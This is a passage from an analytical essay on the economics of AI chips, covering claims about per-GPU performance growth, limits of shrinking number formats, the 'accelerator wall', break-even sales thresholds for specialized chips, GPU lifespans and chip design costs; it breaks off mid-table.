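Del Sozzo and colleagues mainly criticize "Huang's law", the claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that AI performance per GPU more than doubles each year. Nvidia's 2024 version compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2016 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in 2024, including the benefit of sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or about 138 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues call this a misleading account of past progress and an even worse forecast, because the number formats can't keep getting shorter.

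Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4 in the thousandfold gain. Sparsity accounts for another factor of 2. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year. The 2024 chip also has two dies, and counting only one reduces the gain to about 66-fold, or 69 percent a year. That is almost the same as the 68.7 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for 16-bit speed in the fastest GPU of each year.

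Dally's thousandfold gain is about 100 percent a year. The same correction, removing the factor of 16 for number formats, lowers it to 51 percent a year, which is still twice the growth rate of Intel's desktop CPU throughput in Flamm's data for 2005 to 2016.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also mix number formats to some extent. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips. The 32-bit series switches in 2020 to a format called TF32, which takes up 32 bits in memory but keeps only 10 of the 23 bits that ordinary FP32 uses for the digits of a number. Both growth rates are therefore somewhat high as measures of progress at constant precision. All the speeds are theoretical peaks, based on a clock speed that the chips can hold only briefly.

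The FP64 series, the purest of the three, shows that 64-bit speed among each year's fastest Nvidia GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. The B300 of 2025 has so few 64-bit units that Del Sozzo and colleagues reclassify it as a GPU with limited 64-bit hardware. Speed fell because Nvidia chose to give less of the chip's area to 64-bit units, which compete for space with the tensor cores that run neural networks. AMD chose differently, and its best GPU of 2025 is 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters a great deal to some scientific users.

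The FP64 figures are the closest available measure of how Nvidia's chips improve for buyers who don't want AI. They probably understate what Nvidia could have achieved for those buyers, because it gave up 64-bit speed to gain speed elsewhere. But they confirm that 64-bit users could not use much of the improvement since 2022.

### Performance per dollar

Faster chips have also become more expensive, so speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, speed per dollar grew 41 percent a year for 16-bit calculations and 31 percent for 32-bit, while memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 5 to 8 percent a year. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its data-centre GPUs, and the researchers left a third of the chips out of this calculation because they could find no reliable price.

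For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the research group Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them. The sample covers 24 chips, including some from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. In an earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of about 33 percent a year.

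The 49 percent figure averages two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one big change of generation are weak evidence of a trend.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. This removes most of the gain from shorter formats, which makes the 49 percent more impressive than a similar rate that includes that gain. But some of the gain remains. Nvidia's B300 does about three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, while earlier chips did twice as many, so hardware that only 4-bit users benefit from raises its score.

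Prices create a bigger problem. Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin, but Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners for them. By this method, Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. The difference would probably be much smaller for an outside customer. Nvidia's margin also affects the trend, because a price cut would raise performance per dollar without any technical progress. Nvidia received most of the spending, so its prices strongly affect the average.

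### The accelerator wall

Designers have specialized AI chips in stages, so the gains have come in several jumps rather than the single jump that Thompson and Spanuth assume. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its data-centre GPUs in 2016, matrix instructions in 2017, support for sparsity in 2020, 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022 and 4-bit ones in 2024. Each step can happen only once, so continued progress requires new ones.

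Other kinds of specialized chip ran out of such steps. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, separated the gains of specialized chips into a part that came from better transistors and a part that came from better design. They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much faster a chip should get from its transistors alone, given its process node, area, clock speed and power. They then calculated:

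specialization return = measured gain / gain expected from the transistors

A specialization return of 1 means that the newer chip uses its transistors no better than the older one did.

| Type of chip | Gain in performance | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders | 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips |
| GPUs drawing video games | up to 16× | 1.0–1.6× |
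| Reprogrammable chips running the AlexNet neural network | 24× | up to 6× |

The pattern is clearest in Bitcoin mining, where the best dedicated chips were about 600,000 times faster than a CPU for the same area of silicon. A factor of roughly 1,000 came before or with the switch to dedicated chips, and a factor of 600 came afterwards. Transistors accounted for a factor of about 300 in the later gain, and better design for only about 2. Design contributed little because a mining chip calculates one fixed function repeatedly, and there are only so many ways to lay that function out in hardware. The blog Computer Architecture Today describes such tasks as computationally confined.

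Neural networks were the exception in 2019, with a specialization return (the gain from better design rather than better transistors) of up to 6. Fuchs and Wentzlaff thought this was because the field was young, and they expected the return to level off as the field matured. It had already stopped rising among the fastest designs. They used the term "accelerator wall" for the point where design improvements run out. They projected that if transistors stopped shrinking at 5 nanometres, neural networks on reprogrammable chips would see a further gain of only 2.1 to 3.4 times before reaching it.

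Those projections are too low, if only because chipmakers have since gone beyond 5 nanometres. The GPU data also covered only video games and stopped with the generation before Nvidia's matrix instructions. Most of the gain that Dally credits to complex instructions came later, and it would have shown up as a large specialization return while the return on games was flat. The study is a good guide to mature, fixed tasks, but it gave little indication of how soon neural networks would become such a task.

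If AI chips reach such a wall, later gains will come mostly from better transistors, which also improve other chips. A large AI-specific share of past progress would then be a poor estimate of the future share.

### How much further number formats can go

Smaller number formats were the largest source of gain in both of Dally's breakdowns, but they can shrink only so far. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching 1 bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two.

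Getting to 4 bits already took some ingenuity. Most weights in a network are close to zero, but a few are much larger. Spreading the 16 values that 4 bits allow evenly over the whole range would waste most of them on the few large weights. Nvidia instead cuts off the extremes, accepts some error there and places the values where most of the weights are. According to Dally, choosing the cut-off well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Nvidia's format also gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. If a 2-bit format needed the same scale factor, it would take up 2.5 bits per number, so each number would shrink by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

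The gain from halving the number of bits has also shrunk. Dally's factor for number formats was 16 after the two halvings from 32 bits to 8, or 4 per halving. The next halving, from 8 bits to 4, only doubled it to 32.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), in its November update, concludes that formats have "little or no room to shrink further". But Dally expects them to go well below 4 bits and says that some of the details are in unreleased Nvidia products. He also notes that data compression can store a number in less than one bit on average when some values are much more common than others. This would make weights more efficient to store and move, but the chip would still have to unpack them before multiplying, so it would not make the arithmetic more efficient in the same way. Dally knows more than outsiders about Nvidia's plans, but he also has an obvious interest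 in being optimistic. Even he calls the step from 32 bits to 16 "really easy" and expects the next one to be harder.

Even if he is right, two more halvings at a factor of 2 each would provide a factor of 4, compared with the 32 already achieved, so progress in number formats can't continue at the same rate for another decade.

The latest generation gives some idea of what progress looks like as the easy steps run out. Between Dally's two talks, the total gain rose fivefold, from 1,000 to 5,000. Going to 4 bits contributed a factor of 2, and using two dies instead of one contributed another factor of 2. Everything else contributed about 25 percent. A buyer has to pay for both dies, and Dally conceded that counting the second was cheating "a little bit" and that the gain per die is really 2,500.

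### Other sources of improvement

Better memory may be the most valuable of designers' other options. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights it needs for each token. If the chip is serving a single user, it uses each weight for just one multiplication before reading the next, so the multipliers are idle most of the time. Serving many users together lets the chip use each weight more often per read, but each user then waits longer. Dally gives about 250 tokens a second per user as a typical figure for Blackwell, and says Nvidia hopes to reach 2,500 to 5,000. More memory bandwidth and faster links between chips would help achieve that, while more multipliers or shorter waits for instructions would do little.

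Better packaging is one way to increase memory bandwidth. A Blackwell GPU has eight stacks of memory chips beside its two dies, and Dally lists three-dimensional memory stacking as a future direction, so there is still room for improvement. Bandwidth has grown far more slowly than peak speed, so for a user whose model is limited by memory, actual progress has been well below the headline rates.

Chips could also exploit sparsity further. Dally and a colleague reported in 2015 that they could remove most of the connections in some neural networks without losing accuracy, but Nvidia's current chips benefit from removing only half. Each removed connection becomes a zero, and zeros in unpredictable places disrupt the regular flow of numbers that makes matrix multiplication efficient. Dally describes one of his own research chips as "almost exactly the wrong way" to handle them. Nvidia achieved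 a twofold gain in its products about five years after the 2015 result, by forcing the zeros into a regular pattern.

Another Nvidia research chip suggests that efficiency has room to improve. Using 4-bit numbers with half of the inputs set to zero, it reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100 using 8-bit numbers. The comparison favours the research chip, which has an area of only 0.153 square millimetres, achieved its result at a very low voltage and does not have to support a large memory or communicate with thousands of other chips. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Dally expects the rapid gains to continue through improvements in arithmetic, sparsity, memory and circuits.

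A more radical option is to design a chip for one model or a family of similar models. Such a chip could not repeat most of the gain that Hameed and colleagues reported. Their custom units were 16 times more efficient than general parallel hardware, mostly because they removed overhead that AI chips have already eliminated. Dally puts the instruction overhead of Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11 percent, so removing all of it would save about a tenth of the energy. A model-specific chip would have to get most of its advantage in other ways, for example by keeping the weights next to the multipliers so that it never has to read them from a separate memory chip.

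Such a chip is also vulnerable to changes in the models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model at the end of 2024 with a new way of calculating attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. A chip with the older method wired into it could not have run the new one efficiently. Dally's rule is to build in only what almost every model needs, such as matrix multiplication, and to leave the rest to software. Nvidia gives up some efficiency on any given model but can sell one design to buyers whose models differ.

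## How many chips a specialized design must sell

A buyer who needs computing for several years can spend the same money on one specialized chip or on a series of CPUs, each faster than the last. The specialized chip is much faster at first but costs more than each CPU because fewer buyers share its design cost. Thompson and Spanuth use this comparison to derive a formula for the number of chips a specialized design must sell before buyers are better off with it than with CPUs.

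### The break-even formula

The formula uses these quantities:

- Pu is the performance of a CPU bought today and Ps that of the specialized chip, so Ps/Pu is the speedup.
- λ is the yearly rate at which CPUs improve at a constant price, and r = ln(1 + λ) is the same rate in continuous form.
- m is the number of years a buyer keeps each CPU.
- TFC is the total fixed cost of the specialized design, and N is the number of chips sold.
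- κ is the variable cost of making one chip, which Thompson and Spanuth take to be the same for both kinds.
- T is the number of years for which the price of one specialized chip would keep a buyer supplied with CPUs.

Over T years, the specialized chip delivers Ps × T of computing. The CPUs start at Pu and improve at rate r, so together they deliver Pu × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. By the definition of T both options cost the same, so the specialized chip is the better buy when

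Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The right-hand side is the average performance of CPUs over the T years, relative to the CPU on sale at the start. A chip with a speedup of 10 wins if CPUs average less than 10 times their starting performance over the period.

T depends on the prices. If a specialized chip costs five times as much as a CPU, the same money buys five CPUs in a row, which last 5m years. Each specialized chip costs its maker κ plus a share of the fixed cost, TFC/N. CPUs have fixed costs too, and Thompson and Spanuth found that Intel's were about equal to its variable costs, so they put the full cost of a CPU at 2κ. They also assume that both makers charge the same percentage markup, which makes the ratio of prices equal to the ratio of costs:

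T = (m/2) × (1 + TFC/(κN))

### The thresholds

They set m to 4 years, TFC to $30 million and κ to $50. The value of κ is Intel's cost of goods sold in 2015 (about $20 billion) divided by the roughly 400 million processors it sold. A CPU therefore costs $100 in all, and T = 2 × (1 + 600,000/N).

For a speedup of 10, the two sides of the first formula are equal when rT is about 3.6. The rest is division:

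1. If CPUs improve 48 percent a year, r is 0.392 and T is 9.2 years. Solving for N gives about 167,000 chips. Each one costs $230 to make, of which $180 is design cost.
2. If CPUs improve 8 percent a year, r is 0.077 and T is about 47 years. N is then about 27,000, and each chip costs nearly $1,200.

| Speedup | Chips needed, CPUs improving 48% a year | Chips needed, CPUs improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
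| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Slower CPU improvement lowers the threshold because CPUs take longer to catch up with a specialized chip. For any given speedup, the product rT is fixed, so when the rate of improvement r falls to a fifth, the catch-up time T becomes five times as long. Buyers can then pay as much for a specialized chip as 47 years of CPUs would have cost, instead of 9 years, so the maker can recover the design cost from fewer buyers. The threshold falls most for small speedups. It falls by a factor of twelve for a twofold lead, which CPUs used to erase in under two years, but by a factor of less than six for a hundredfold lead.

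The $30 million figure is for a design on an older process node. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of a leading-edge design at about $80 million in 2018. The number of chips it must sell rises in proportion, to about 71,000 for a tenfold speedup when CPUs improve slowly.

Thompson and Spanuth consider a tenfold speedup realistic, based on the range of programs that Google ran on its TPU. Nvidia reports GPU speedups ranging from 5 times for a plasma physics program to over 35 times for a neural network. Researchers at Intel objected that such comparisons use poorly optimized CPU software. With well-optimized software on both sides, they found that GPUs were only about 2.5 times faster. Thompson and Spanuth reply that few applications get that much optimization.

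### What happens if chips are retired after six years

No buyer keeps a chip for 47 years. If CPUs improve by 8 percent a year, they would overtake a chip with a tenfold lead after 30 years, but under the formula the buyer would keep using that chip for another 17. The period is this long because Thompson and Spanuth set T by price alone, with no limit on how long a chip stays useful.

A more realistic version fixes the service life at L years and compares how much computing each dollar buys. The specialized chip delivers Ps × L for a price of πs. Over the same L years a CPU user buys L/m processors at a price of πu each and gets Pu × (e^(rL) − 1)/r. The specialized chip is better when

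Ps/Pu ≥ (πs/πu) × (m/L) × (e^(rL) − 1)/(rL)

The table applies Thompson and Spanuth's other inputs to this formula with L = 6. They did not make this calculation themselves.

| Speedup | 48% a year, original | 48% a year, six-year life (own calculation) | 8% a year, original | 8% a year, six-year life (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 8,200 | 15,000 | 2,600 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 93,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
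| 2× | 1,000,000 | 1,240,000 | 81,000 | 161,000 |

A six-year life gives the buyer far less service from each chip, but it also avoids the years when the chip would be slower than a new CPU. For a tenfold speedup at 8 percent, these two effects happen to cancel, so the threshold stays at 27,000, but it doubles for a twofold speedup.

The slowdown of CPUs also matters less than in the original model. It lowers the tenfold threshold from 93,000 chips to 27,000, a factor of 3.5, whereas Thompson and Spanuth found a factor of 6. Fast-improving CPUs have less time to pull ahead over only six years, so the rate of improvement makes less difference.

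The 8 percent rate is disputed. At the 23 percent a year derived above from Byrne and colleagues' regressions, the tenfold threshold would be about 42,000. The value of m should probably be higher too. Thompson and Spanuth quote Intel's chief executive as saying in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four, yet they keep m at 4 in both periods. A CPU that lasts longer is cheaper per year of use, so a specialized chip must sell more units to compete with it. Raising m to 6 increases the tenfold threshold at 8 percent from 27,000 to about 41,000. Specialized chips therefore lost some of the benefit they got from the slowdown when CPU users responded by keeping their machines longer.

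### How long AI chips stay in use

The choice of six years needs evidence, because AI chips don't last that long in the most demanding work. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward that had already left frontier training, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. The true figures are slightly lower, because developers publish models weeks or months after training them. Five designs is also a small sample.

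After that the chips do other work, such as inference or training smaller models. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after its launch, and Google and Microsoft both withdrew the older K80 after about seven, according to Zeoli's investment newsletter *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay run intensively for five to six years and then do lighter work for several more.

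Few of these chips wear out. Operators of one academic cluster physically replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year, although that was only six cards in total. A common estimate that 9 percent of H100s fail each year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 of them, when faults in the GPUs or their memory stopped the run 220 times in 54 days. But Zeoli points out that most such faults need only a restart.

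A chip can lose most of its resale value while it still works. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building AI servers from second-hand parts, collected prices from eBay. By March 2026, an A100 about six years old sold for $1,900, 84 percent below its original price, and a V100 about eight years old sold for $60, a fall of 99.4 percent. Six years seems a fair estimate of a GPU's useful life, since buyers still paid a meaningful amount for one at that age but almost nothing for one two years older.

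In *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy says he thinks six years is too long. He noted that H100s rented for over $8 an hour at their peak but about $2.10 in December 2025, when A100s rented for $1.35. He concluded that owners were covering their running costs plus a small margin, and in effect charging nothing for the hardware. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 700-watt H100 uses only 7 cents of electricity an hour, a small part of the rent. Owners also pay for buildings, networks and staff, but Kshirsagar doesn't say how much.

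Kshirsagar's other, stronger argument is that a data centre with a fixed power supply has to remove old chips to make room for new ones, so an old chip can be worth replacing while it still earns more than it costs to run. How soon that happens depends on how quickly efficiency improves. Kshirsagar cites an index that rates Blackwell chips as about 25 times as efficient as older ones. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does only about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that short chip lives are less of a problem, because new data centres typically earn back their cost within a few quarters and old chips can move to easier tasks.

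How long chips last is also disputed because it affects company profits. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, according to AFP (2025). The investor Michael Burry calls such assumptions fraud and estimates that the largest companies will understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the assumed lives are unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that old chips that still work don't prove that buying them was worthwhile, and this applies equally to specialized designs.

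The threshold is not very sensitive to how long the chip lasts. If CPUs improve 8 percent a year, a chip with a tenfold speedup has to sell about 49,000 units if it lasts three years, 37,000 if it lasts four and 21,000 if it lasts eight. But all the evidence above is about GPUs, which stay in use partly because they can switch to other work. A chip built for one algorithm can't do other work, so it may become useless when its users change algorithms.

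### Other assumptions in the model

Specialized chips and CPUs can have different markups. Doubling the specialized chip's markup would raise the six-year tenfold threshold at 8 percent from 27,000 chips to about 56,000, while doubling the CPU's markup instead would lower it to about 13,000. A company that designs chips for its own use, as Google did with its TPU, pays no markup on the design, so it needs fewer chips than an outside seller would.

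Thompson and Spanuth also add up performance over time, valuing a calculation the same whenever it is done. A calculation done in year six is usually worth less, because by then CPUs can do it more cheaply. If each calculation is valued at what it would cost on a CPU of the same year, the tenfold thresholds over six years become about 57,000 at 48 percent and 26,000 at 8 percent. Zeoli likewise describes a GPU's earning power as concentrated in its early years.

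Thompson and Spanuth also make the simplifying assumption that the CPU user always has the latest CPU. They justify this by pointing out that firms replace part of their equipment all the time. But someone who buys one CPU every four years spends most of that time with an outdated one. Accounting for this in their original model lowers the tenfold threshold from 167,000 to about 119,000 at 48 percent, and from 27,000 to about 25,000 at 8 percent.

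These two changes hardly move the threshold when CPUs improve slowly, but they move it a great deal when CPUs improve quickly. The claim that a tenfold speedup needs some tens of thousands of $50 chips today is therefore fairly robust, unlike the claim that it used to need six times as many.

Each unit of performance is also not always worth the same. Decoding a film ten times faster than anyone can watch it doesn't help the viewer, though the chip may use less energy. In other cases, extra speed makes something possible for the first time. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for the previous year's best entry. Its designers used GPUs to train a much larger network than they could have trained on CPUs in the same time, and spreading a year's worth of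 that computing over ten years would not have been an equal substitute.

Finally, the specialized design in the model never improves. In practice, buyers can replace an old specialized chip with a newer one, which makes specialization more attractive to them. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. But each new design also brings a new fixed cost, which the maker has to recover before its own next design or a competitor's takes over the market. If a design sells for only two years, the maker must sell 13,500 chips a year to reach a threshold of 27,000.

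New specialized chips also often compete with GPUs instead of CPUs. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips gain about 32 percent a year in performance per dollar. Using that rate instead of 8 percent in the six-year formula raises the threshold for a twofold advantage from 161,000 chips to 450,000. The absolute numbers mean little here because they still assume $50 chips, but their ratio shows that a chip with a twofold advantage has to sell about 2.8 times as many units if it competes with GPUs instead of slowly improving CPUs.

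### Measuring the market in dollars

The number of chips a specialized design must sell depends on the cost of each chip. In both versions of the formula, N is proportional to TFC/κ, so if the design cost and the cost per chip both rose a hundredfold, the threshold would stay the same. A threshold calculated for $50 chips can't simply be applied to Nvidia's H100, which sold for $34,000 at launch.

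In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) compare the design cost with what a company already spends on a task, including energy and hardware, instead of counting chips. Under their "two-for-two rule", a specialized chip for a data centre at least breaks even if the existing spending is more than twice the design cost and the chip at least halves the cost of each operation. In their example, a company such as YouTube spends $30 million a year converting videos between formats. A chip that cost $10 million to design and halved the cost of this work would save $15 million in the first year.

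The rule is one case of a simple formula. If a chip makes the work s times cheaper, it saves a fraction 1 − 1/s of the existing spending, so the design pays off when

existing spending × (1 − 1/s) ≥ design cost

| Cost advantage (s) | Existing spending needed to justify a $30 million design |
|---|---|
| 1.2× | $180 million |
| 2× | $60 million |
| 10× | $33 million |
| 100× | $30.3 million |

Increasing a chip's advantage from twofold to a hundredfold only halves the market it needs, so Khazraee and colleagues recommend trading some of a large advantage for a cheaper design. In their data, a set of masks, the stencils for printing a chip, cost about $5.7 million at 16 nanometres and $700,000 at 65 nanometres. Chips on the older node use more energy per operation, but many specialized designs are so far ahead of a CPU that they would still beat it.

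A company that already spends a great deal on computing can recover the cost of designing a chip that is only slightly more cost-effective. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimated that designing a chip for large language models would cost about $35 million and that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year. It calculated that a chip only 1.14 times as cost-effective as the GPUs would recover its design cost in a year. With the same figures, the formula above gives 1.16.

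Unlike Thompson and Spanuth's model, the formula leaves out how much the alternative improves while the chip is in use, so it works best when the savings repay the design quickly. But it includes energy, which is an important correction. A 65-watt CPU running constantly for four years uses about $230 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than double the $100 that Thompson and Spanuth count for the CPU itself. For chips that run all day, leaving out energy makes specialization look less worthwhile than it is.

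The formula also helps explain why companies build chips for a range of similar tasks. In *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021), Zhang, Huda and colleagues used software to search for new designs for neural-network chips and compared simulations of them with Google's third TPU. Chips designed for a single network averaged 3.7 times the TPU's performance per watt of rated power, and a chip designed for several networks achieved 2.4 times. If costs fell by the same factors, the single-network chip would need existing spending of 1.4 times its design cost, and the shared chip 1.7 times. That is about 25 percent more, but serving two networks with equal existing spending would double the spending the shared chip could draw on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even chips for one network could be practical for moderate-sized data-centre deployments.

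### The cost of rewriting software

A program written for a CPU usually won't run on a specialized chip until someone rewrites it. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting at $11 a line. They assume a programmer who earns $75,000 a year plus 30 percent in taxes and benefits, works 1,780 hours a year and writes five lines an hour.

A program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, which raises the threshold by less than 4 percent. Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million to rewrite, which would raise the tenfold threshold at 8 percent from 27,000 chips to about 470,000. Thompson and Spanuth doubt that such a rewrite is even technically possible. The real cost per line might be higher, because specialized chips often need lower-level programming languages that fewer people know. Anything that speeds up coding beyond five lines an hour,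 which Thompson and Spanuth take as the upper limit for a human programmer, would lower the threshold.

They charge the full cost of rewriting software to a single chip design, but software can outlast the chip. Nvidia created the programming language CUDA to make its GPUs easier to use, and when a program written in CUDA also runs on the next GPU, its owner has to pay for most of the conversion only once. A new competitor's customers have to pay to leave CUDA, so its chip has to be enough of an improvement to cover that cost too.

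A user who has moved to a specialized chip would have to pay to rewrite their software again to return to CPUs. Even if CPUs started improving quickly again, it would therefore take a larger improvement to win those users back than it would have taken to keep them.

### Tasks that stay on general-purpose chips

Some tasks have too few users to justify a specialized chip. Thompson and Spanuth's interviewees gave the example of climate modelling, where specialized hardware could in theory produce more precise models, but the community is small and mostly still uses ordinary commercial chips. A market of about a thousand processors is well below every threshold in their table.

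Databases have plenty of users but are poorly suited to specialized chips. Customers make transactions at unpredictable times, so a chip can't schedule the work in advance, and processing transactions in parallel is risky. If someone with $125 in the bank makes two $100 withdrawals at the same moment, a system that checks both against the original balance will approve both. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no specialized chip is widely used for such databases, although there is easily enough demand to cover the cost of one.

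A task can also change too quickly for a design to sell enough chips. Sales are spread over several years, and a design loses the later ones if users switch to a different calculation after one year. Google's TPUs, for example, multiply matrices on a grid of 128 × 128 units, which suited the neural networks of the time. EfficientNet, a later family of image-recognition networks, used a new kind of step that needed only about an eighth or a ninth as much arithmetic. But according to Zhang and colleagues, a common way of running that step could keep at most 9 of every 128 units busy. Some developers put the older kind of step back into part of the network because it ran faster on the chips they had. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same risk within a chip. If designers give 30 percent of the area to a function that later falls out of favour, buyers have paid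 for area they don't use.

The remaining obstacle is coordination. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips to pay for a design, but none can order enough alone, and organizing them is expensive. Cloud companies solve part of this problem by buying or designing the chips and renting them out, as Google does with its TPUs. A maker can also add specialized circuits to a chip that already has a market. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* gives the example of Nvidia's tensor cores, which are for AI and share a chip with circuits for scientific simulation, so buyers in both fields pay for the design.

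Users who don't yet know that they want the chip are harder to organize. Even sophisticated computing companies told Thompson and Spanuth that they were very unsure whether a redesign would work, let alone how much they would gain. More often, people try out hardware that already exists and discover what it is good for. Deep learning researchers found GPUs this way, after sales to video game players had paid for the chips' development.

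## What a specialized chip costs now and who can pay

Thompson and Spanuth based their thresholds on a design cost of $30 million, or $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018. In 2026, estimates for a leading-edge chip range from a little over $100 million to more than $700 million. Most of the companies now paying for custom AI chips already spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

### Why estimates of the design cost differ

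The highest figures come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), which estimates that a large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). The chip designer Marvell showed analysts similar figures, which VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) lists as $249 million at 7 nanometres, $449 million at 5, $581 million at 3 and $724 million at 2. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, gives over $540 million for a 5-nanometre chip in 2020.

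All these numbers probably come from IBS. Marvell's 2-nanometre figure is almost identical to IBS's, and the trade group's figure matches a 2018 IBS estimate of $542.2 million cited by the circuit-board supplier ALLPCB. If Marvell's 5-nanometre figure also came from IBS, then IBS had lowered its estimate by 17 percent.

SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* calls charts of this kind incorrect. In 2022 the research firm reported that several startups it had worked with had developed 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including all software, which is 20 to 30 percent of Marvell's figure.

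Much of the gap depends on what a company already has. IBS assumes that the company starts with nothing and develops everything itself. But according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), only 20 to 30 percent of the logic in most complex chips is new, and designers reuse or license the rest. Software is the largest item in the IBS estimate, at $314 million of the $725 million, and an established company already has much of it.

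If real 3-nanometre designs also cost 20 to 30 percent of the published figure, they cost roughly $120 million to $175 million. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) gives similar figures of over $100 million for Nvidia and $170 million to $260 million for Apple. A company's first AI chip may cost more. *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*, published by Live in the Future, a minor site that collects press reports, cites Bloomberg for an estimate of about $500 million.

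### Verification, masks and failed designs

Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that verification, or checking that the chip works, takes 65 percent of design time, or 8 to 15 months. IBS estimates that it costs $154 million for a 2-nanometre chip. This spending is worthwhile because a bug found after manufacturing starts can cost $50 million to $100 million and delay the product by 6 to 12 months.

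Part of that cost is for new masks. SemiAnalysis estimates that a full set costs over $10 million at 7 nanometres and around $40 million at 3 nanometres. Even experienced companies need several attempts. Intel made six revisions of its Ice Lake server chip before selling it, and by mid-2022 it had made twelve versions of its successor, Sapphire Rapids, without finishing.

Intel can spread those costs over enormous sales, but a startup might not survive them. The risk of failure also raises the minimum market size needed to justify a chip. If only half of a company's designs reach production, sales of each successful chip have to cover the cost of two designs.

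### Fewer chips, more revenue

The number of chips a design must sell is proportional to TFC/κ, the fixed cost divided by the cost of making one chip. For AI chips, the manufacturing cost per chip has risen even more than the design cost. Live in the Future cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's B200 costs $5,700 to $7,300 to make. Little of that is for the processor silicon, and most of the rest is for memory and packaging. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the foundry's price for a 5-nanometre chip at $238.

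The table compares Thompson and Spanuth's example with an AI chip that costs $500 million to design and $6,500 to make.

| | Thompson and Spanuth's chip | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (TFC) | $30 million | $500 million |
| Cost of making one chip (κ) | $50 | $6,500 |
| TFC/κ | 600,000 | 77,000 |
| Chips needed for a tenfold speedup, CPUs improving 8% a year | 27,000 | 3,400 |
| Total cost that sales must cover | $31 million | $522 million |

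The AI chip's maker has to sell only an eighth as many units but bring in about 17 times as much revenue. A small community of users is more likely to need 3,400 chips than 27,000, but it would have to pay over $150,000 for each.

Most new AI chips compete with GPUs instead of CPUs. If the same AI chip had a six-year service life and a twofold advantage over GPUs that improve 32 percent a year, its maker would have to sell about 58,000 units and bring in about $880 million.

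### Older process nodes

Khazraee and colleagues recommend older nodes for many specialized chips. They modelled the choice of node for Bitcoin mining, Litecoin mining, video conversion and neural networks. Their results for neural networks show how the best node depends on market size.

| Node | Design cost | Cost of doing the work, as a share of its cost on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
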